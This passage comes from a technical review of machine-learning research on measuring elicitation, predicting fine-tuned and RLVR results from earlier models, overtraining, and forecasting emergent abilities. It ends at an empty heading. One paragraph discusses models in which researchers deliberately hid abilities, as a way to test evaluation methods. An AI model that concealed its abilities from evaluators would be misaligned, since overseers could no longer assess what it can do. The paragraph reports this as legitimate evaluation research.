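EDL also depends on training settings such as batch size, even when the model and the task stay the same. Developers usually update a model after a batch of examples rather than after each one, so every label in the batch is encoded with the same version of the model. In the elicitation example, the labels took 3.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 bits to encode because the model trained after each one. If it had trained on all four as one batch, each label would have taken about 3.0 bits. With the same final loss, the EDL would have been 12.0 − 1.2, or 10.8 bits, instead of 3.6. With a batch of 100, it would have been 270 bits.

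A learning rate that is too low also increases the number of bits needed to encode the early labels, because the model takes longer to improve. Donoway and colleagues regard EDL's dependence on the training procedure as a strength, since some procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others. That is reasonable for comparing procedures, but someone who wants to know about the model has to hold the settings fixed, or try many and report the lowest EDL at which the model reached a given level of performance. Like the counts of adjustable parameters, that figure would be an upper bound on what the model needs, because an untried setting might give a lower one.

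Errors in the test loss can also obscure a small EDL, because the formula multiplies the test loss by the number of training labels. If the loss on individual test labels has a standard deviation of 1 bit and the test set has 400 questions, the standard error of the test loss is 0.05 bits. This adds an uncertainty of only 0.2 bits to the EDL with four training labels, but 50 bits with 1,000. Testers looking for elicitation therefore need small training sets, and they should average over several, because the number of bits needed to encode four labels depends heavily on which four they are.

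The framework so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no fixed list of labels for Alice to send. Donoway and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for later work, and for now the number of adjustable parameters is the more practical measure for RLVR.

### Tasks that need both

Some tasks, such as the question about the father of the singer of a recent hit, draw on both old and new knowledge. EDL gives one total for both.

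A tester can sometimes divide the total between groups of questions. Suppose a set of 1,000 translation questions includes 900 about French, which the model knows, and 100 about an invented language. The French questions contribute 20 bits, mostly from learning what kind of answer the test requires, and the others contribute 400. The overall average of 0.42 bits per question would be misleading for either language, since the average is about 0.02 for French and 4 for the invented language. This method works only if the tester knows which questions belong together, and it is much harder when one answer mixes old and new knowledge, as in the question about the singer.

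Averages can also hide a rare ability. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that saves 5 bits on 1 per cent of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. In an evaluation of dangerous abilities, those questions may matter most, so a tester should measure the loss on them separately.

EDL also doesn't show which earlier ability a model is using. Jain and colleagues found small models that were counting a's instead of b's, and EDL could have been low for those models. Testers therefore still need questions that a model would get wrong if it used a shortcut.

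### Who decides what counts as elicited?

If researchers define an ability as elicited whenever EDL is low, then the claim that elicitation needs little information is true by definition. They need another way to tell whether the model had the ability before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues knew it did in one experiment because they had taught it the skill beforehand, but this works only for skills that researchers add themselves. For an ordinary model, researchers could sample many answers before fine-tuning, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did with biomedical codes, and check whether the items the model sometimes got right were the ones that needed the fewest bits.

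The models in which Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities would allow a harder test, because the experimenters knew the abilities were present however the models behaved. Such a model might give the right answer a probability of only 1 in 1,000, so the first label would take about 10 bits to encode. If overcoming the concealment took many examples, the EDL could be as high as for a new ability. EDL would then measure how hard the ability was to reach, which matters to anyone trying to use it, but would not show whether the model already had it. Researchers could find out how often this happens by fine-tuning these models alongside copies that never had the ability and comparing the two at several levels of concealment.

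## Does a better pre-trained model fine-tune better?

A developer can measure how many bits fine-tuning supplied only after doing it. Before then, anyone choosing among several pre-trained models has to guess which will be best after fine-tuning. Performance in pre-training is a fairly good guide when the models differ greatly in size or amount of training, but it can fail badly among models of the same size. In one experiment with 50 same-size models, choosing whichever of two models had the lower perplexity gave the wrong answer about two times in three. Additional pre-training can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning.

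### Models of different sizes

Researchers first studied this question with image recognition. In 2019 Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le took 16 networks trained to classify pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and adapted each to 12 other collections. ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.96 with accuracy after fine-tuning. When they left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation was 0.99, but this result depended heavily on how the networks had been trained. Several common training techniques slightly improved a network's ImageNet accuracy but made its output much less useful for other tasks.

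Two years later Samira Abnar and colleagues ran more than 4,800 experiments on image models with between 10 million and 10 billion parameters. They found that as accuracy on the original task rose, accuracy on the new tasks levelled off. In extreme cases, getting the best result on a new task required lower accuracy on the original.

Berivan Isik and colleagues studied language models fine-tuned for machine translation. More pre-training generally improved a model's translations after fine-tuning if the pre-training text was similar enough to the translation task. When the match was poorer, more pre-training sometimes made the translations worse, even while the model's loss on translated text kept falling. *EvoLM* cites another scaling study, in which the gains from fine-tuning depended more on model size than on the amount of pre-training data.

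Recent work suggests that the trend is real but uneven. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines models that learn chemistry from molecules written as text. Their pre-training loss fell steadily with more parameters, data or computation, but their results varied greatly between later tasks. Predictions can be unreliable even without fine-tuning. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to predict larger models' task scores from smaller models' pre-training loss. The expected straight-line trend fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple power law relates benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget on several popular benchmarks,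 if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed.

A trend across model sizes is of little help in choosing between similar models. Suppose that lowering the pre-training loss by 0.1 raises the score after fine-tuning by 4 points on average, and that other influences move each model's score up or down by about 3 points. If two models' losses differ by 0.5, the expected difference in score is 20 points, and the better pre-trained model will almost certainly score higher. If their losses differ by 0.02, the expected difference is 0.8 points, and the other influences will usually matter more. The agreement between perplexity and the train-before-test rankings is therefore of little help in choosing between similar models, because the models ranked varied greatly in size.

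### Fifty models of one size

Zeng and colleagues compared models that were all the same size. They continued the pre-training of a model with 1 billion parameters in 50 ways, using 100 billion tokens each time. Thirty-five of the variants combined seven training objectives with five learning rates. The other 15 changed the mixture of text sources, kept only documents of certain lengths, or labelled each document with its source.

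The objective is the kind of prediction the model is trained to make. Causal language modelling is the usual next-token prediction. Span corruption removes short stretches of text, about 15 per cent of the tokens, and the model fills the gaps. In prefix language modelling, the model is given the beginning of a passage and learns to continue it. The other four objectives were mixtures of these.

The team fine-tuned all 50 variants for three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of models, the team checked whether a measure available before fine-tuning correctly identified the one that would do better afterwards, which guessing would do half the time.

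| Predictor | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier using all five | 75% | 73% | 75% |

A few-shot score on a task was the best predictor of fine-tuned results on the same task only for questions that came with a document. The few-shot commonsense score correctly predicted which of two models would be better at commonsense after fine-tuning in only 57 per cent of pairs. For questions answered from memory, the few-shot score did slightly worse than guessing.

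The team trained the classifier, a small program, on pairs with known results from 30 of the models, tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random divisions. On the same divisions, the best few-shot score was right in 69, 72 and 68 per cent of pairs. The classifier was about seven points more accurate on two of the tasks and almost no better on the other. Its accuracy typically varied by four to six points between divisions, so with only 50 models the size of its advantage is uncertain.

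### Why perplexity did worse than guessing

A measure unrelated to the result would be right in about half of the pairs. Perplexity was right less often, so a developer who always picked the model with the worse perplexity would have been right in 62 to 67 per cent of pairs.

The models' different training objectives explain part of this. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favours the causal models, which were trained on that task throughout, over the gap-filling models, which were not. The five gap-filling models trained on the standard text mixture had worse perplexity on average than the five causal ones, but after fine-tuning they averaged about 74 on commonsense reasoning, compared with about 71 for the causal models.

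That is not the whole explanation, because the team's detailed results show that perplexity often fails to predict performance after fine-tuning even among models with the same objective. Five of the prefix models differed only in their learning rate. From the lowest rate to the highest, perplexity got about 3 per cent worse, while the commonsense score after fine-tuning rose from 70.0 to 73.5. Five models trained on a mixture of gap-filling and causal prediction showed almost the same pattern, with a rise from 70.4 to 73.4. Changing the learning rate alone could therefore produce the reversal.

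The choice of text for measuring perplexity also mattered. The team used the Pile, a varied collection that includes code and scientific papers. Six of the prefix models had the same learning rate but different mixtures of training text. The one trained on the most varied mixture had the best perplexity on the Pile but the lowest commonsense score after fine-tuning (70.4, against 72.3 to 72.8 for the rest). Perplexity on text that resembled the later task might have predicted these scores better.

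The experiment is strong evidence that developers should not assume the model with the lowest perplexity is the best of its size. It only weakly supports the idea that worse perplexity is generally a good sign, because the result depends on what the team chose to vary. If the team had tried fewer learning rates and objectives and more mixtures of text, perplexity might have been a better or worse guide.

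The same caution applies to the best few-shot score. Under all seven objectives, that score jumped by more than 4 points between the third and fourth learning rates, while the commonsense score after fine-tuning changed by about a point or less. The measure may therefore have succeeded partly because it separated the models with high learning rates, which mostly fine-tuned well, from the rest.

Even so, the predictions could save a developer some work. The few-shot score and the classifier were right only about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the closest results after fine-tuning, but about 90 per cent of the time for the fifth with the largest differences. Mistakes were therefore most common when choosing the wrong model made the least difference. When Zeng and colleagues used the classifier to rank the candidates, the best model for each kind of task was among the top seven or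 eight, so the rest would not have needed fine-tuning.

Another option is to run a short fine-tuning trial and predict the final result from it. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining measurements from a standard trial run with a description of the dataset. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs, its predictions were more accurate than those made by extending the early part of the learning curve. All the runs started from the same Qwen model, so they show that the method can compare datasets and settings, but not whether it can compare pre-trained models.

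### Equal loss, unequal results

Models can have the same pre-training loss and still differ in how well they learn later tasks. Hong Liu and colleagues showed this in 2022 in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They produced such models by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by using a larger model, or by changing the training algorithm. Among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less, did better on later tasks.

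Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that weight decay, a routine training setting, can make pre-training performance and fine-tuned performance diverge. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a model learns from further training, and they measure it by the model's score after fine-tuning. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a chosen constant. Many developers set this constant to 0.1. Han and colleagues pre-trained models with different values of the constant and then fine-tuned them on six reasoning datasets.

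| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best value for pre-training loss | Best value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest pre-training loss did not give the best result after fine-tuning, and a model trained with a higher value did better. The pattern also held on five commonsense and language datasets and one safety dataset, and when the team varied other training settings. But the value can be set too high, and a value of 10 could seriously damage pre-training. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the best value fell with longer training, so these figures are a poor guide to the right setting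 for a large commercial model.

If flatness or some other internal property explains the differences, measuring it might predict fine-tuned performance better than the loss does, but so far this has not worked dependably. In the chemical models, neither a flatness measure based on the same mathematics as Liu's nor a second measure of the model's state reliably predicted later performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested several measures of how small language models arrange their internal representations. One was fairly strongly related to fine-tuned performance on Python code but not on mathematical web pages, and none predicted performance consistently on both.

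### Overtraining

Besides weight decay and learning rate, developers choose how much data to pre-train on. More data usually improves a base model, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that it may not improve the model after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, that its developers had saved at different points in one long training run. They fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

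Before fine-tuning, the versions kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with human preferences, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, the set of school science questions. Overall it did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token version, so the second half of the pre-training had brought no lasting benefit. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although losses of 2 or 3 per cent are small for that term.

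The effect depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned the same versions to answer questions about images, scores on that task did not fall with more pre-training, though scores on some general tests did. A developer who cares only about that task would still prefer the longest-trained version.

The effect also depended on the model. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens. Some developers train models at ratios not far below this. Llama 3 8B, for example, had about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Very large models usually have far fewer.

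### Growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues attribute overtraining to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters as pre-training continues. They pre-trained small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Then they added random noise to the parameters and measured perplexity again. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early on, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so more training still helped. Later the added damage outweighed the improvement, and perplexity after the noise started to rise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve.

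They also proved that this happens in a much simpler network, which learns one feature of its task after another, beginning with the strongest. Suppose a feature has strength σ. Learning it removes σ² from the loss, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, at a cost of about cσ, where c grows with the size of the network and the amount of noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by about

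cσ − σ².

If c is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.8 and learning one of strength 0.5 lowers it by 0.15, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. The weak features that a network learns late therefore raise the loss, although they would lower it if there were no noise. The proof shows that the explanation is coherent, but it may not be correct for real language models, which are much more complicated.

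Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduces the damage because the parameters change less, but they may then change too little for the model to learn the new task. For the small models, Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best result on each new task. With enough pre-training, perplexity on the new task still got worse for two of the six tasks, which means that the model had become worse at learning. Perplexity on the original web text got worse for four, but this means only that the model forgot more of what it knew.

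### Is it the tokens or the learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reproduced the increase in forgetting but suggested a different cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which may let the model settle in a sharper region of the loss landscape.

In one dimension, each training step multiplies the distance from the best setting by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the distance halves. With s = 25, the factor is −1.5, so the distance grows and the model leaves the region. The limit is s = 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore keeps the model out of regions with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200. A model that finishes pre-training in a sharp region is easily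 disturbed when fine-tuning begins. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that language models, which use more complicated training methods, behave this way.

The best evidence comes from two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, sharpness and forgetting should also have risen while the rate was constant.

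However, sharpness and sensitivity are partly the same thing. Calculating exact curvature takes too much computation for large models, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed, much as Springer and colleagues had done. Rofin and colleagues add the timing of the increase, which connects it to the learning rate.

Springer and colleagues' small models complicate this explanation, because they all finished pre-training with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The lower rates could still be responsible, since a longer schedule spends more steps at them. Settling this would require varying the number of tokens and the number of steps at a low rate separately. Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also measured forgetting, not performance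 on new examples of the task being learned, so their results provide little evidence about whether overtrained models learn less.

Other experiments partly support these findings. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests how much a tiny disturbance during fine-tuning changes the resulting model. Longer pre-training made the outcome more stable for small image models, but not consistently for versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. In billion-parameter language models, it could make the outcome less stable. *EvoLM* (2025) follows models with up to 4 billion parameters through several stages of training. The benefit of further pre-training for later stages levelled off at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and performance on some tasks fell. This is much earlier than the decline in OLMo-1B, so a single threshold is unlikely to apply to all models and tasks.

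### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune at a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at various rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate that does not harm performance on the new task. This is sensible, but the trade-off that Springer and colleagues described still applies.

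Developers can also change pre-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the usual schedules, which lower the learning rate to a tenth of its maximum or to zero, with one that keeps it constant after a short warm-up. The constant rate gave better results after fine-tuning, although lowering the rate is normally better for the base model. High learning rates were also associated with better fine-tuned models in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. A less sharp starting point might explain this, but nobody has reported the sharpness of those models.

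A third approach is to make the change from pre-training to fine-tuning less sudden. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again uses OLMo-1B and gradually replaces the pre-training objective with the fine-tuning one. This preserved good performance on the new task and reduced the harm from overtraining. Mixing a fixed share of pre-training text into fine-tuning also helped. The harm from overtraining therefore depends partly on how developers fine-tune the model.

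Developers can also include some of the post-training data in pre-training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried this on a 135-million-parameter model. When the model was later trained on a third dataset, it forgot less of both earlier stages and learned the new data better. This held for all four training sequences tested. The method might also help overtrained models, but the experiment did not test them directly.

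### Agents that practise without rewards

Similarly, an agent that learns by acting can explore its surroundings before anyone gives it a task, and one might expect longer exploration to help it learn a later task faster. In 2021 Michael Laskin, Denis Yarats and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to test this. The agent first controls a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker or a robot arm, for up to 2 million steps without any reward from the task. During this phase it generates its own goals, for example by seeking situations it cannot yet predict. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a rewarded task such as running or reaching for an object.

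None of the eight tested methods solved the benchmark's 12 tasks. Longer exploration did not reliably improve results after adaptation, and with several methods they levelled off or got worse. An agent that seeks novelty may spend the extra time learning unusual movements that don't help it walk.

Sai Rajeswar and colleagues largely solved the benchmark in 2023, reaching about 94 per cent of a reference score while learning only from images. Their agent used its free exploration to learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and then planned with that model when given a task. The benchmark fixed the amount of exploration, so the improvement came mainly from what the agent learned and how it used it. Unlike a habit of moving in unusual ways, a model of how a body moves is useful for almost any task with that body.

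### Using small models to forecast larger ones

Fine-tuning a small model can also help predict what a larger one will do without fine-tuning. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models improve. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing and then starts to rise, a pattern researchers call emergence. The scores of the weaker models can't be used to predict where the rise will begin. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on the task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it begin in even weaker ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar shift when they fine-tuned Pythia models for MMLU.

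Snell and colleagues describe each curve with the equation

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. A is how steeply it rises as the loss falls below E. They then model how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C.

The constants k, α and C come from fitting both equations together to many fine-tuning runs. The team forecasts the few-shot result by setting D to the number of examples in the prompt.

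Suppose the fit gives k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.9, using natural logarithms. The formula then gives the loss at which the score starts to rise: 2.44 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 2.21 after fine-tuning on 500, and 1.94 with a five-example prompt. A laboratory whose best model has a loss of 2.1 would see the ability after fine-tuning on 500 examples but not with a five-example prompt. It could forecast that the ability will appear in the prompted model when the loss falls to about 1.94.

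The team tested the method on OpenLLaMA models, for which they could check the forecasts. They fitted the equations to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the few-shot scores actually began to rise. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the correct loss. They then removed the better versions of the small model to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

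| Benchmark | How much more computation the first successful larger model used |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

These figures are somewhat generous. They use the earliest successful forecast for each benchmark, and on GSM8K a slightly later forecast just missed the 0.1 limit. The team also compared different formulas on the same four benchmarks, where they already knew the answers. A difference of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large difference in scale, as the team's forecast for Llama 2 shows.

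That forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16 per cent of them at the first attempt. After fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 2, Snell and colleagues estimated that few-shot success would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower. Reaching that loss with the same training data would require a model with about 325 billion parameters, within an estimated range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has tested the forecast directly, because Meta never released a larger Llama 2. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on much more data, so that model's success at programming neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

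A more practical use is to compare sources of pre-training text before paying to train a large model. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on different text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, the team correctly forecast that the second version would begin to succeed at MMLU at a higher loss, and so earlier in training. The loss was measured on the same web text for both versions. This is only one comparison, but it concerns the choice a developer has to make, which is between two ways of pre-training rather than between two sizes.

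Forecasts can reach much further when the small models already succeed occasionally. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts pass rates for Pythia 12B without any fine-tuning. Its predictions became reliable once the best model in the fit had used between about a hundredth and a three-hundredth of Pythia 12B's computation. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported predictions across a factor of 1,000 in computation for abilities that had already appeared. Their own method is for the harder case in which the prompted model shows no sign of the ability. It predicts across a factor of four, which may give too little warning of a dangerous ability.

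The researchers do not know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which success begins. It might bring out an ability that the small model already has, or it might speed up a change that further pre-training would have produced anyway. The forecast can work either way, because it depends only on a regular relationship between that point and the amount of fine-tuning data. That relationship may not hold for models with a different design, or for tasks such as long projects that combine many skills, where fine-tuning on a few hundred examples might not help a small model at all.

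## Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so they have to decide which fine-tuned model to continue with. The model with the best score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may not be the best after RLVR. At least in mathematics, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts is a better predictor of its performance after RLVR than its SFT score. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that it could not already solve in many attempts. Recent experiments suggest that RLVR can extend an ability the model partly has, but cannot create one it lacks entirely.

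### Why an average score can mislead

RLVR learns only from problems on which at least one sampled answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 time in 100. In 64 attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 per cent. If it solves the problem 1 time in 10,000, the chance is about 0.6 per cent. An ordinary test would probably record a failure in both cases, although RLVR could soon start to improve the model in the first case and would rarely have a correct answer to learn from in the second. Many training runs sample only eight answers per problem, which reduces the chances to about 8 per cent and 0.08 per cent.

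Two models with the same average score can therefore improve by very different amounts under RLVR. Suppose model A always solves 30 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30 per cent chance on every problem. Both average 30 per cent with one attempt. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, distinguishes them, because it is still 30 per cent for A but almost certainly 100 per cent for B. A would learn nothing from RLVR on these problems, because its answers to any one problem are all right or all wrong. For B, about 94 per cent of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, so training can make the right ones more probable.

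### How SFT scores mislead

Kang and colleagues tested how well scores after SFT predict scores after RLVR. They trained hundreds of models from Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B or Qwen3 4B, first with SFT on worked solutions written by stronger reasoning models and then with RLVR. They scored the models on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the experiments took more than a million hours of processor time. A single RLVR run took up to five days, so a developer could not easily train every candidate model this way.

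In the Llama experiments, the score after SFT explained 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RLVR. The model with the higher SFT score was therefore usually a reasonable choice, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

One cause of the mismatch was repetition. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes through the same examples, but its score after RLVR stopped rising after two. Eight passes gave a better score than two after SFT but a visibly worse one after RLVR, despite using four times as much computation. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments two passes through half of the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after RLVR.

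SFT results were also misleading when the training examples were chosen for being short. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random selection, but scored lower after RLVR. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model would have written anyway, so they are easy to learn but prepare it poorly for harder reasoning.

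Qwen3 was the most extreme case. Its final score fell as the team repeated the SFT data, even though its score right after SFT was well above the base model's. A developer who looked only at the score after SFT would have chosen training that made the final model worse.

### Better predictors

Kang and colleagues tested two other predictors, pass@64 and the loss on worked solutions that they had held back from SFT. This loss starts to rise when a model trains on the same examples too many times, even while its benchmark scores are still improving. The table gives each predictor's R squared for the score after RLVR.

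| What differed between the models | Starting model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Which examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | not applicable | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | not applicable | 0.98 |

The team got these figures by fitting a straight line to half of the models, predicting the final scores of the other half, and repeating this with 100 random divisions. The results for Mistral in the second row varied a lot between divisions, so they do not clearly show that held-out loss is better than pass@64.

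Pass@64 also ranked the candidates better than the score after SFT did. Its rank correlation with the final scores was 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the SFT score. A developer who only wants to pick the best candidate can use this ranking without running RLVR. Predicting the final score itself requires a few RLVR runs to fit the line.

Held-out loss cannot be used to compare models trained on different collections of examples, because it also depends on how closely each collection resembles the held-out solutions. Among models trained on the same collection, it was far more useful than perplexity was in Zeng and colleagues' comparison of pre-trained models, possibly because it was measured on text much closer to the later task.

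The experiments covered only mathematics and one form of RLVR, group relative policy optimization. Measuring pass@64 requires at least 64 answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute when each answer is long, and the team used 256. They left Qwen3 out of the table because its final scores were nearly the same whatever SFT it had received. They recorded the best result from at least four RLVR runs for each kind of SFT, so predictions will probably be somewhat less accurate for a developer who can do only one run.

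### Is the earlier model a ceiling?

If RLVR only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, then the model's pass@k at large k before training is close to a limit on what training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this was true of the methods then in use.

The researchers compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another comparison, the trained model's lead of nearly 30 points eventually disappeared.

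A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose that before RLVR a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 60 problems, a 2 per cent chance on each of 30 harder ones and no chance on the last 10. It averages about 31 per cent with one attempt and solves about 90 of the 100 problems in 256 attempts. If RLVR raises its chance on the first 60 to 90 per cent but lowers its chance on the 30 harder ones to zero, the model averages 54 per cent with one attempt and never solves more than 60. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training, when the score with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

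Their other tests mostly supported the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the earlier model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve. The earlier model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test used only two problems. The team tried six versions of the training algorithm, and with each one, the trained model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the earlier model's pass@256. The trained model was therefore still unreliable at much of what the earlier model could occasionally do.

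SFT on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested. This is good evidence that SFT can add something the base model lacked, which is unsurprising when the examples come from a more capable model.

Pass@k can show that a model had an ability, but not that it lacked one. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row probably has less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of success on each attempt, but that chance need not be zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain a correct solution if sampled enough times, but they regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. Those numbers are reasonable for research, but a user without an answer key could not tell which of 1,024 answers was right. Making a rare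 solution dependable is therefore a large practical improvement, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can also reach a right answer by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the team checked manually that its judgements were reliable. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after RLVR than before at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

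They also proved that RLVR can favour good reasoning even though the program checks only the answer. Let p be the chance that the model reasons correctly, α its chance of a right answer when it does, and β its chance when it does not. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Correct reasoning earns more than this average by

(1 − p)(α − β),

and faulty reasoning earns less by p(α − β). If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average reward is 0.42. Correct reasoning earns 0.48 more than that and faulty reasoning 0.12 less, so training shifts the model towards correct reasoning. The proof requires large groups of answers and assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

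If p is zero, however, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The proof therefore explains how correct reasoning becomes more common, but not how it could appear in a model that never produced any.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and read some of the base model's reasoning. Among school mathematics problems that the model solved in less than 5 per cent of attempts, it had solved 25, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems, the same was true of 5 of 6. These checks suggest that luck does not explain most of the base model's successes, though the samples were tiny. The two teams may also have applied different standards. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, which could penalize a base model that skips steps.

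Programming is a cleaner test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there. But Wen and colleagues cite a study by Chen's team in which the trained model kept a clear advantage in pass@k on recent programming problems, for up to 1,024 attempts. The crossing is therefore common, but it does not occur with every trained model.

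### Longer training

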